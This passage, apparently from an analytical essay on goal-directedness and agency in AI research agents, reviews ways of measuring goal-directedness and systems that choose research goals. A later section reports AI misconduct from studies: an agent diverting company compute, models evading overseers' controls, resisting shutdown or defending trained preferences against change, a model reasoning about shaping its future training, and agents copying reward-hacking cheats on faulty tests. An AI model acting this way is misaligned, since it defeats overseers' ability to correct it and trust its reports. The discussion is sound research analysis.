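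Suppose, with invented numbers, that three blocks are 10, 8 and 6 cm tall. The possible two-block towers are 18, 16 and 14 cm tall, so choosing at random gives an average of 16. Given its errors in estimating the heights of single blocks, a model should build the 18 cm tower 80 per cent of the time and the 16 cm tower otherwise, for an average of 17.6. In the actual task, it builds the 18 cm tower 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent of the time, for an average of 16.8. Its goal-directedness is (16.8 − 16) / (17.6 − 16), or 0.5. Another model, which estimates heights so badly that it could average 16.8 at best, would score 1 for building the same towers.

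To make full use of its ability in this task, a model mostly needs to repeat its measurements. A model that measures a 10 cm block and a 9 cm block once each will get their order wrong about 23 per cent of the time. If it averages nine readings of each, the error rate falls to about 1 per cent.

The other tasks add thinking and building.

| Task | What the model must do | Abilities tested separately |
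|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, as equal as possible, and state the answer | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Find such an arrangement and build it | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
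| Combined | Do all this with blocks of unknown height | All five |

The researchers made building harder by causing a fifth of the model's actions to go wrong at random and adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to a fifth of the replies it received.

### What the 2025 tests found

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. They seemed to score slightly below 1 on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the other models scored clearly below 1 on some tasks, though several reached 1 on cognitive effort.

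The goal-directedness scores differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness on it because they built towers about as well within the larger task as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when tested on building alone but did no better than the others on the whole task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

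The most common shortfall was in measuring the blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when measuring them was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Research agents behave similarly when they notice a flaw in their work but report the conclusion anyway.

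A longer task also means a longer prompt, which can make a model less accurate. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so prompt length can't fully explain their weaker results on the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement, it did not reach the level its abilities allowed.

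The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers measured how persistently each one rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The evidence is modest because every task involved stacking blocks, and they say that establishing the property would take hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

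The rankings are also out of date because newer models have overtaken all eight. The researchers left out reasoning models, which most research agents now use, because these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The study is therefore more useful for its method than for its findings about particular models.

The method assumes that the model can work out how the parts of a task fit together. If it can't, a low score reflects poor planning. According to the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach, though in three tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The method also measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Developers may also have trained the model to keep its output short, and a model that stops measuring after one reading could be pursuing that goal effectively.

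### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Another way to measure goal-directedness starts from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal so far as assuming one helps to predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a calculation. In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese predicts action d in situation s with probability

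p(d | s) = e^(βU(d, s)) / Σ e^(βU(d′, s))

where the sum runs over all available actions d′, U is how much an action gains the mouse, and β is how reliably it picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best action. One finds the β that fits the behaviour best and compares the prediction with a random guess among the n available actions:

MEG = average of ln p(d | s) − ln(1/n)

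MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. "Maximum entropy" means that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of success. For this mouse, the best prediction gives an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that moved at random would score 0.

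MEG does not distinguish between lacking an ability and not using it. A mouse that always tries to reach the cheese but confuses left and right a fifth of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that can tell left from right but goes the wrong way equally often because it doesn't always try gets the same score. If reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, the ratio of Everitt and colleagues gives the confused mouse a score of 1 and the lazy mouse 0.6.

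MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as a measure of the evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. They calculated it for a system that behaved perfectly in a small grid world with a cliff, then enlarged the area that counted as the goal. The score fell because more ways of behaving would now have succeeded anyway. The score also depends on what one measures. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own output, since one can always invent a goal that rewards exactly that output. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore be pointless. For a research agent, one would have to score something the text is supposed to bring about, such as a correct estimate of a program's accuracy.

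Random choice is also an easy rival to beat. A thermostat behaves far from randomly, but a simple rule accounts for it about as well as a goal does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore compare the goal hypothesis with the hypothesis that the system is a "device", which responds to its inputs by a rule. If both are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

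Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their test, a device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The odds below are calculated from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle does | Better description | Odds |
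|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | Device | About 300 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random | Device | About 12 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another, and the observer allows for a change of goal | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| Takes the same path, but the observer assumes a single goal | Device | About 1 trillion to 1 |

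The inefficient route is still evidence of an agent because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple rule would have led there. The last two rows describe the same path, but the conclusion reverses when the observer considers a different set of hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

The comparison also applies fairly naturally to research. A program that always looks for duplicate records and then retrains is easy to describe as a device. Another agent might look for duplicates in one project, question the labels in another, and repeat an experiment in a third because the result looked lucky. The hypothesis that this agent wants to know whether the score is sound is much shorter than a rule that covers all three behaviours.

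### Looking inside the model

Even an observer with unlimited data on a system's behaviour may be unable to determine what the system believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for systems that choose actions using an internal model of the world. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned what each one does. The observer wants to know which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different internal models can fit everything observed so far and still lead to opposite choices for these patients. The observer can sometimes rule out one of the choices, and this is easier if the new situation was already common among the observed cases.

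Observers can usually assume that an animal's goal is food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from that goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. It suggests studying systems such as coding agents, whose actions can contradict their statements.

Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an output. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model saw a complete map of a maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made the optimal move 97 per cent of the time on 7-by-7 maps and 79 per cent of the time on 15-by-15 maps. Rotating or mirroring the maps made no significant difference.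 The model fetched a key in every run where it needed one to open a door. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having.

They then trained probes, small programs that estimate a particular fact from the model's activations. One probe reconstructed the map as the model seemed to represent it before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and it placed the model and the goal, on average, within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 58 per cent were right on the reconstructed one. In those cases, the model may have been moving efficiently towards the place where it represented the goal. A purely behavioural test would have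 counted these moves as evidence against goal-directedness.

The 58 per cent probably overstates how many wrong moves the reconstructed map explains. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. If the model acted on the reconstructed map, its moves should also fit that map better than the real one, but overall they fitted it slightly worse. Arghal and colleagues reply that the probe has to pick a single square even when the model represents a location only vaguely. When they allowed several candidate squares, the moves fitted the reconstructed map better than the real one, although extra candidates also make any move more likely to count as right.

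Another probe predicted the model's next moves. Using activations from after the model's reasoning, it got the next move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent using activations from before the reasoning and 25 per cent by chance. It did best at predicting all of the next five moves when it used activations from before the reasoning, getting them right 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance. So the activations contain some information about the route before the model writes any reasoning, which is at least weak evidence of planning.

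But a probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues edited the activations to place the model or the goal somewhere else. Editing single layers at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they edited every layer at once. It is therefore unclear whether the model uses the map that the probes found to make its choices.

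Despite this, probes could provide information that answers and traces don't. When an agent fails to follow reversed evidence, a probe might show whether the agent misread the data or read them correctly but answered from memory. Only the second would be a failure to use an ability the agent has.

### Whether the goal is in the system or in the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or something to eat, and each goal can predict the same run. Looking inside the mouse may not show which goal it has, since different systems can realise the same goal in different ways. A goal may also depend on things outside the system. For example, the mouse might be looking for cheese while representing only something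 yellow. On their view, a score describes how well the observer's model fits the system, not a property of the system itself.

To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, which read the activations of a single network while it works. The weights of separately trained networks can differ for many reasons unrelated to the task, and a classification task is a doubtful example of a goal.

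Their objection about interacting agents is more serious. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Research systems such as Google's Co-Scientist consist of several agents that respond to one another, so one could probably apply MEG to the whole system but not easily to each agent.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They argue that calling something an agent requires deciding where it ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. These decisions make up a reference frame, and the same system can be an agent in one frame but not in another. The boundary matters a great deal for research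 agents. For example, The AI Scientist looks more thorough than its base model would, because some of its careful behaviour comes from its scaffold.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system can be interpreted as acting optimally towards a goal, given certain beliefs, although the interpretation may be trivial. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which can be described as having that goal. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) treats the observer's role in such interpretations as a reason to look for a different kind of theory that explains how a system initiates its own actions.

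Finding a goal that fits a system therefore establishes nothing by itself, but some attributions can still be better than others. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet observers who agree on the frame will agree on the speed. The comparison is imperfect because physics has rules for converting between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet defined frames for agency precisely. They suggest choosing frames by how well they predict a system's behavior. For example, allowing for a change of goal predicted the path of the triangle that changed balloons far better than assuming a single goal or a simple rule did, so an observer who refused to consider such a change would have been making a mistake.

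Everitt and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by stating the goal in the prompt and scoring progress towards it. Rajcic and Søgaard agree that this could help with the confusion between having a goal and being able to reach it, and that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions. However, a model may have other goals as well. The Blocksworld prompt said that there was no limit on measurements, so a model that stopped early was not obeying a stated budget. An experimenter could add a command that returns twenty readings at once. A model that used it would be pursuing accuracy while avoiding long work. That explanation would be less plausible if the model still took a single reading.

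### What it would take to test research agents

No published study appears to apply any of these measures to research tasks. The closest is probably the gene experiment with hidden names. The Claude agents scored 93 per cent with hidden names and 58 per cent with visible names, and guessing among four options gives 25 per cent. If the first score is what the agents could do and the second is what they did, the ratio of Everitt and colleagues is (58 − 25) / (93 − 25), or about 0.5. The analogy is rough because hiding the names changed the task instead of isolating a part of it, and because an agent with good reason to distrust the reversed data would score badly for behaving sensibly.

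A proper test could use many versions of the film-review case, each with a known amount of overlap between the training and test files, and score the agent on how close its final figure comes to the true accuracy. Separate tests would check whether the agent can find reviews that appear in both files, interpret a difference between two groups, and retrain the program without the shared reviews. A simulation would then combine these results to estimate the score the agent would get if it fully used these abilities. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) uses part of this approach outside toy worlds. It gives agents an accurate plan for a web task, so any remaining failures are failures to carry out the plan.

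In research, however, seeing which step is needed is often the hardest part. An agent that can find shared reviews when asked may never think of looking for them, and its low score would then reflect a missing ability. Before each run, the experimenter could ask a separate copy of the agent to list the checks it would make. If the copies regularly list the search for shared reviews but the working agents skip it, the agents have the ability and are not using it.

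Combining the parts may also be a separate ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, finds that they often carry out most individual steps correctly and still fail the whole task. In their simulation, Everitt and colleagues assume that a fully goal-directed model would combine the parts without loss. That is reasonable for five blocks, but much less so for a project with hundreds of steps. Research also requires the agent to uncover information for itself. Arghal and colleagues tried mazes that the model could see only in part, but gave up because GPT-OSS-20B, and even the stronger GPT-5.1, kept retracing their steps and walking into known dead ends. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

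The ratio also becomes unreliable when an agent's abilities barely exceed chance. If R* − R₀ is only 0.1, an error of 0.05 in measuring R changes the ratio by 0.5. Reducing such errors takes many runs. Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask, for each number of blocks, which is easy with blocks but hard with projects that last for days.

A partial test would still be worthwhile. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one agent cut its planned exploration short with most of its time left. It looks much like a model that measures each block only once. To check whether the resemblance is real, researchers could give a fresh copy of the agent only the abandoned hypothesis and ask for the best test of it. If the copy designed and ran a much stronger test, the original agent had the ability and the time to do better but didn't use them.

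## Who chooses the goals of the research

Everitt and colleagues gave each model a goal and measured how far the model worked towards that goal. Scientists also have some say in their goals. A research agent might choose its research question, choose subgoals, or pursue something nobody asked for. In the film-review case, the researcher chose the question and the agent chose only subgoals, such as searching for shared reviews.

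The accounts of agency described earlier make different demands on a system's goals.

| Account | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Van Lier's active role in science | No choice of goals, since the system need only intervene and observe |
| Beisbart's analysis of experimenting | An aim of learning, which a good choice of subgoals can reveal |
| Dung's profile | Any goal for minimal agency, and subgoals for planning |
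| Butlin's criterion | No choice of goals, since the rewards in training can come from someone else |
| *Agency as a functional kind* | Modelling what one's actions would bring about, which choosing subgoals well usually involves |
| Chai and Railton's profile | Subgoals, though a system that cannot revise its end goals has more limited agency |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's threshold | New goals from the system's own history, which means eventually pursuing something nobody assigned |
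| Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions | Norms that arise from sustaining oneself, which choosing a question does not supply |
| Timaite and Castelle's relational view | No particular choice of goals, but people must hold the system answerable |

None of these accounts requires a system to choose its own research questions. But several groups are trying to build systems that do, and these would be much more independent than systems that only answer questions they are given.

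### Choosing ideas for a fixed task

Existing systems already choose subgoals on a large scale. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a system from Google that manages a growing pool of research ideas. It groups similar ideas, ranks the groups and the ideas within them, and decides whether each new experiment should pursue a promising direction or explore a neglected one. A separate agent writes the code for the idea, and a fixed program scores the result. If f(x) is the score of idea x, c(x) the cost of testing it and N the total budget, the system looks for

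max f(xᵢ), subject to Σ c(xᵢ) ≤ N

On ten benchmark tasks, which included making standard algorithms run faster, AIM beat the strongest rival by 1.6 percentage points on one group of tasks and 4.9 on the other. It reached the rival's best score up to 3.1 times as fast.

Choi and colleagues call AIM "fully autonomous", and it has a great deal of freedom over x, including the freedom to introduce a direction unrelated to any earlier idea. But people choose the task and the scoring program, and AIM cannot decide that a different f is more worth maximising. It would satisfy the accounts of agency that require only that a system set its own subgoals, but not van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account.

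### Judging which questions are worth pursuing

Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* separates systems that execute research tasks from systems that help to set the agenda. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, only executes tasks, because people had already decided that those shapes were worth knowing. Other systems predict which topics scientists will combine next, or recommend ideas to them. One of these, SciMuse, generated 4,400 ideas, and 110 leaders of Max Planck research groups rated how interesting they were. Almost a quarter scored 4 or 5 out of 5.

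Khosrowi has four concerns about letting such systems help set the research agenda. One is performativity, where a prediction helps bring about what it predicts. Suppose a system predicts 100 new combinations of topics, and scientists who have seen the list go on to publish on 60 of them. If they would have published on 55 of those anyway, the system mostly forecast their work. If they would have published on only 10, it mostly steered them. Its accuracy is 60 per cent in both cases, and that figure doesn't show whether the work was worth doing. The system might have sped up good projects or revealed ones that people would have missed, or it might have drawn people away from better projects into poor ones. Developers can avoid this feedback by testing a system on old papers, written by people who never saw its predictions, but this only measures how well it anticipates what people do.

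Khosrowi also notes that a predicted link between two topics may be likely because the idea is good, or because well-funded groups that already work together study both. A system trained on publications learns from all of these causes at once. Recommending a project because it is likely would confuse what scientists do with what they should do. Recommending unlikely projects doesn't solve this, since most are unlikely for good reasons.

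Systems that learn from past papers may also be good at recombining familiar ideas but poor at finding new ways to think about a problem. If many scientists use them, research could become more uniform. The evidence so far is mixed. For example, the developers of one automated laboratory reported making 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets, but other researchers doubted that any of the compounds were new.

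The last concern is that choosing what to study, such as a rare disease or a common one, is partly a moral and political decision. The philosopher Philip Kitcher holds that science should seek truths that matter to people, so people have to help decide which ones matter. One compromise is for people to set the values and machines to find the most efficient way to pursue them. Khosrowi objects that researchers often discover what they value as they go along. For instance, many questions about the fairness of algorithms arose only as machine-learning research progressed.

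Human funding committees are also biased, conservative and swayed by fashion. Khosrowi replies that automation spreads the same fault much more widely. This reply is good if most of a field relies on one or two systems, but weaker if scientists consult many systems or ignore them. Performativity is also a smaller problem for a research agent that carries out its own suggestions, because no human reader has to act on them. One can then ask directly whether the result justified the cost. For systems that advise people, a funder could give randomly chosen research groups access and have a panel compare the groups' later work without knowing which had used the system. The panel would still need a standard for what was worth doing, and Khosrowi is right that the developers have not supplied one.

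### Curiosity as a formula

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, are more hopeful. They propose defining curiosity, surprise and interest as quantities that a computer can calculate and maximise, with definitions that apply equally to people and machines.

AI researchers already use a simple version of curiosity, in which they reward a game-playing agent for actions whose consequences it predicts badly. Many such agents learn to play well without receiving the game's score. But this definition of curiosity is crude, because random static on a screen never becomes predictable, and an agent that followed the rule literally might watch it forever.

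Surprise has two common measures. Shannon's surprisal, −log p(x), is high when an observation x was improbable. Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation changes an observer's beliefs:

BS = Σ P(h | x) log [P(h | x) / P(h)]

The sum runs over the hypotheses h that the observer considers. Any particular sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, so its surprisal is high. But if the observer is already certain that the coin is fair, the sequence changes no belief and the Bayesian surprise is zero. Bayesian surprise is therefore closer to what a scientist wants from an experiment.

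Interest is harder to define. Psychologists often say that people find something interesting when it is new and complex but they feel able to understand it. Nobody has a good way to compute that feeling. Krenn, who helped develop SciMuse, and Champion admit that even with more than four thousand rated ideas, they cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. A program can learn to predict the ratings without such an explanation, but that raises Khosrowi's question about what it is really predicting.

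They also accept that neither measure of surprise captures the emotion, and they ask what else might motivate a machine, including competition or an artificially finite life. They expect people to keep setting the "grand directions" and allocating resources even if artificial scientists succeed.

### A system that looks for surprises

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that selects hypotheses by Bayesian surprise. People give it a dataset but no research question.

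1. The base model, GPT-4o, proposes an experiment and a hypothesis about its outcome, taking into account the earlier experiments on the same branch of a search tree.
2. The scaffold asks the model ten times whether the hypothesis is true, and the model says yes eight times. The scaffold represents this belief by a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Its parameters are 1 + 8 and 1 + 2, and its average is 9/12, or 0.75.
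3. The model writes code to test the hypothesis on the data, and the scaffold runs it.
4. The scaffold shows the model the results and asks ten more times. This time the model says yes once. Adding these answers to the earlier ones gives parameters of 10 and 12, and an average of 0.45.
5. The average has crossed 0.5, so the scaffold records a surprise. If the model had said yes four times, the average would have been 0.59 and the result would not have counted.

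The scaffold then decides where in the tree to look next. It gives each branch the score

(surprises found / visits) + C √(2 ln(visits to parent) / visits)

where the first part favours branches that have produced surprises and the second favours branches that the search has neglected. The constant C sets the balance between them.

The system tested 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics. It found between 5 and 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods with the same reward, and did best on 17 of the datasets. Of its discoveries, 67 per cent surprised people with graduate degrees in scientific or technical subjects. When Agarwal and colleagues instead rewarded hypotheses that the model simply called surprising, interesting or useful, the share that surprised people was 11, 15 and 21 per cent respectively.

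This is strong evidence that Bayesian surprise works as a way to surprise people, but not that the system chose better questions. In the same study, people's average ratings of how interesting and useful the hypotheses were barely differed among the four rewards. Surprise also depends on GPT-4o's prior knowledge, so a result may score as surprising even if every specialist already knows it. In most cases, the surprise came from data that failed to support a hypothesis the model had rated as likely. A test too weak to detect a real effect would produce the same outcome.

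### Whether designed curiosity belongs to the system

AutoDiscovery chooses its own hypotheses, but people chose the data, the reward, the threshold of 0.5 and the budget. The prompt includes the line "You are a curious researcher". The preference for surprises comes from the scaffold's search rule, and the model's parameters never change. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced surprise with usefulness, the system pursued usefulness instead, so its curiosity is closer to a setting that people can change than to a fixed trait.

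The fact that a designer wrote the rule is not enough to show this. Humans didn't choose to be curious either. Evolution presumably favoured curiosity because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil allow an agent's first goals to come from evolution or from a designer. Unlike evolution, a designer has a purpose for the system, but parents also encourage curiosity on purpose, and people still regard that curiosity as the child's own.

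What happens to a goal after it is set matters more than where it came from. Evolution left people with desires that persist even when they no longer serve reproduction, which is why people eat sweets when they are well fed and use contraception. Similarly, training changes a language model's parameters, and the resulting tendencies may outlast the reward and differ from what the developers wanted. A model trained with a reward for curiosity might keep exploring after the reward is removed. AutoDiscovery's preference for surprises could not persist in this way, because it exists only while the scaffold contains the rule.

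People can also examine their curiosity and decide that a question that fascinates them is a waste of time. A system's curiosity would more plausibly be its own if the system could do this and stayed curious after the reward was removed. Barandiaran and Almendros would probably still object that nothing is at stake for the system. Curiosity helps keep people alive, but AutoDiscovery is no worse off after 500 uninteresting results.

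### Goals without an author

Some of the evidence for goals that nobody assigned comes from systems that do things their developers did not want. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls the pursuit of such goals "implicit agency", which it defines as "goal-directed behavior that is not explicitly specified by the designers". Explicit agency, by contrast, comes from a visible loop that prompts the model to keep acting until the task is done, as a research agent's scaffold does.

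LawZero traces implicit agency to both stages of training. In its account, a model first learns to predict text by people who had goals, including bad ones, and so learns to write as someone with goals would. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this tendency by rewarding the model for carrying out coherent strategies. The argument makes it plausible that models have goals nobody assigned them, but it also suggests a simpler explanation for each case, that the model is imitating a person who had the goal.

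As evidence, LawZero cites a real incident in which an agent diverted its company's computing power to an unauthorised use, and several experiments in which models evaded their overseers' controls or resisted shutdown. Much of this can be explained without supposing that the models chose new goals. In one set of experiments, the models had been told to achieve a goal at all costs, so evading the controls was a subgoal of the assigned task, though such subgoals can be very dangerous. In another, a model seemed to protect preferences from its earlier training when developers tried to change them. Developers had trained those preferences into it on purpose, so the goal came from them, even if they had not meant the model to defend it.

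LawZero acknowledges that each experiment was partly contrived, and that one model stopped misbehaving when told to put ethical principles first. It has an interest in the conclusion, because it is developing an alternative kind of AI that it says would have no reason to acquire goals. The real incident is harder to explain as part of an assigned task, but a single incident can't show whether the agent would have pursued the same goal by other means.

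#### Reasoning about future training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape later models. Højmark and Newman, who work at Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, noticed this while reading transcripts from standard tests. The model considered that developers might train on its output, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future. In some cases it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. Nobody had tried to elicit this reasoning, and it went beyond the assigned tasks, which did not mention training or future models.

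GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals for later. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of habits from reinforcement learning, in which models often speculate about what a task rewards. OpenAI calls such speculation "metagaming" and found that, by the end of this training, it could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

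OpenAI has also found that, during reinforcement learning, an internal model reasoned about its future training. The model sometimes avoided actions that training might reinforce, and sometimes asked its developers to exclude an output from training. At other times it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway, which shows that a model can write about its future training without acting to influence it. The requests are better evidence of agency because they are actions, but the model may also have learned that a conscientious AI would write them.

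### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reward hacking is another possible sign of an unassigned goal, because the agent gets a high score in a way its instructions forbid. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how it spreads from agent to agent. Each agent had a programming problem with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The rules forbade writing special code for the tests and required the agent to report any task it could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

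In the main experiments, which used GPT-5.6-luna, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's programs. An automatic check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

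Several further experiments bear on why they did it.

- **Permission.** One sentence in the instructions, saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat with no example in view. Only 4 of 68 did so without it. When the record showed an accepted cheat but added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent.
- **Method.** Seeing a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.
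- **Lasting effect.** Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

The last result matters most for whether the agents had acquired a goal. Their experience changed what they did on the next problem, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would expect of an agent with a history. But the change mostly disappeared when the conversation ended, so it was more like a temporary state than a lasting trait. It also need not have involved a new goal, since the instructions had made acceptance seem desirable from the start.

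Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Five other commercial models, all from OpenAI, and two small open models cheated more after seeing one. Being in a team can therefore increase cheating, but whether it does depends on the model.

Rejecting a bad result may not be enough if other research agents can still read it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing it from the record would work better. AIM already does something similar, with a component that checks each result for reward hacking and other faults and keeps faulty results out of the history and lessons that guide later experiments.

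### A goal, a habit, imitation or an error

At least four explanations could fit a case in which an agent does something nobody asked for. They predict different things when circumstances change.

| Explanation | What one should then observe |
|---|---|
| A goal | The agent finds another route if the usual one fails, and stops when the behaviour no longer leads to the outcome |
| A habit left by training | The behaviour recurs in tasks that resemble the training, even when it achieves nothing |
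| Imitation | The agent follows examples in its context or familiar patterns from its training text, including pointless ones |
| An error | The agent stops once someone corrects its mistaken belief |

Error explains some of the cheating in Vaid's study. When the record stated that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Simple copying is only a limited explanation, because every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code. The agents' written reasoning often cited the teammate's acceptance, which suggests that they wanted acceptance or took it as permission, but such reasoning may not show what caused the behaviour.

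In a further experiment, researchers could separate the explanations more cleanly by stating in the record that an honest report of the faulty test also counts as accepted. An agent that wants only acceptance would then have no need to break the rule. An imitator would still cheat, but only after seeing a teammate do so. An agent with a habit of making tests pass would cheat even without an example. To check for error, the researchers could first tell every agent which expected answer was wrong and ask it to repeat the rule.

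The important question about GLM-5.3 is whether its actions depend on what it believes about training. Researchers could tell some copies that developers will train on the output and others that developers will delete it, while leaving the task unchanged. If the model is protecting a goal, it should act differently only when training could affect that goal, and perhaps accept a lower score to protect it. If the reasoning is a habit, it may appear in both conditions without affecting the model's actions. Researchers would also need to check whether the model believes what they tell it.

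Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, which would help to find its origin. If it were already common before reinforcement learning, imitation of text about AI would be a good explanation. If it grew with reinforcement learning, their own guess would be more likely. But knowing the origin would not settle whether the model has a goal. A habit can become part of how a system pursues a goal, and researchers could only tell whether this had happened by seeing what the system does when the habit stops working.

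None of these cases involves an agent that took up a scientific question nobody had given it. A laboratory could test for this by letting a research agent finish its assigned project, then leaving it running with its notes, spare budget and no further task. It could repeat the test with copies given notes from other projects. If each copy returned to an anomaly in its own notes and kept investigating after the obvious method failed, its question would have come from its own history. The developers would instead learn what their training makes an idle agent do if every copy tidied its files and wrote a summary.

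## Whether a research agent can be credited with a discovery

Human scientists often make discoveries while working on questions that somebody else gave them, so a research agent might do the same. Mathematics is the best place to look for examples, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so any remaining dispute is mainly about credit. Mathematicians check proofs with Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people must still confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

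### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

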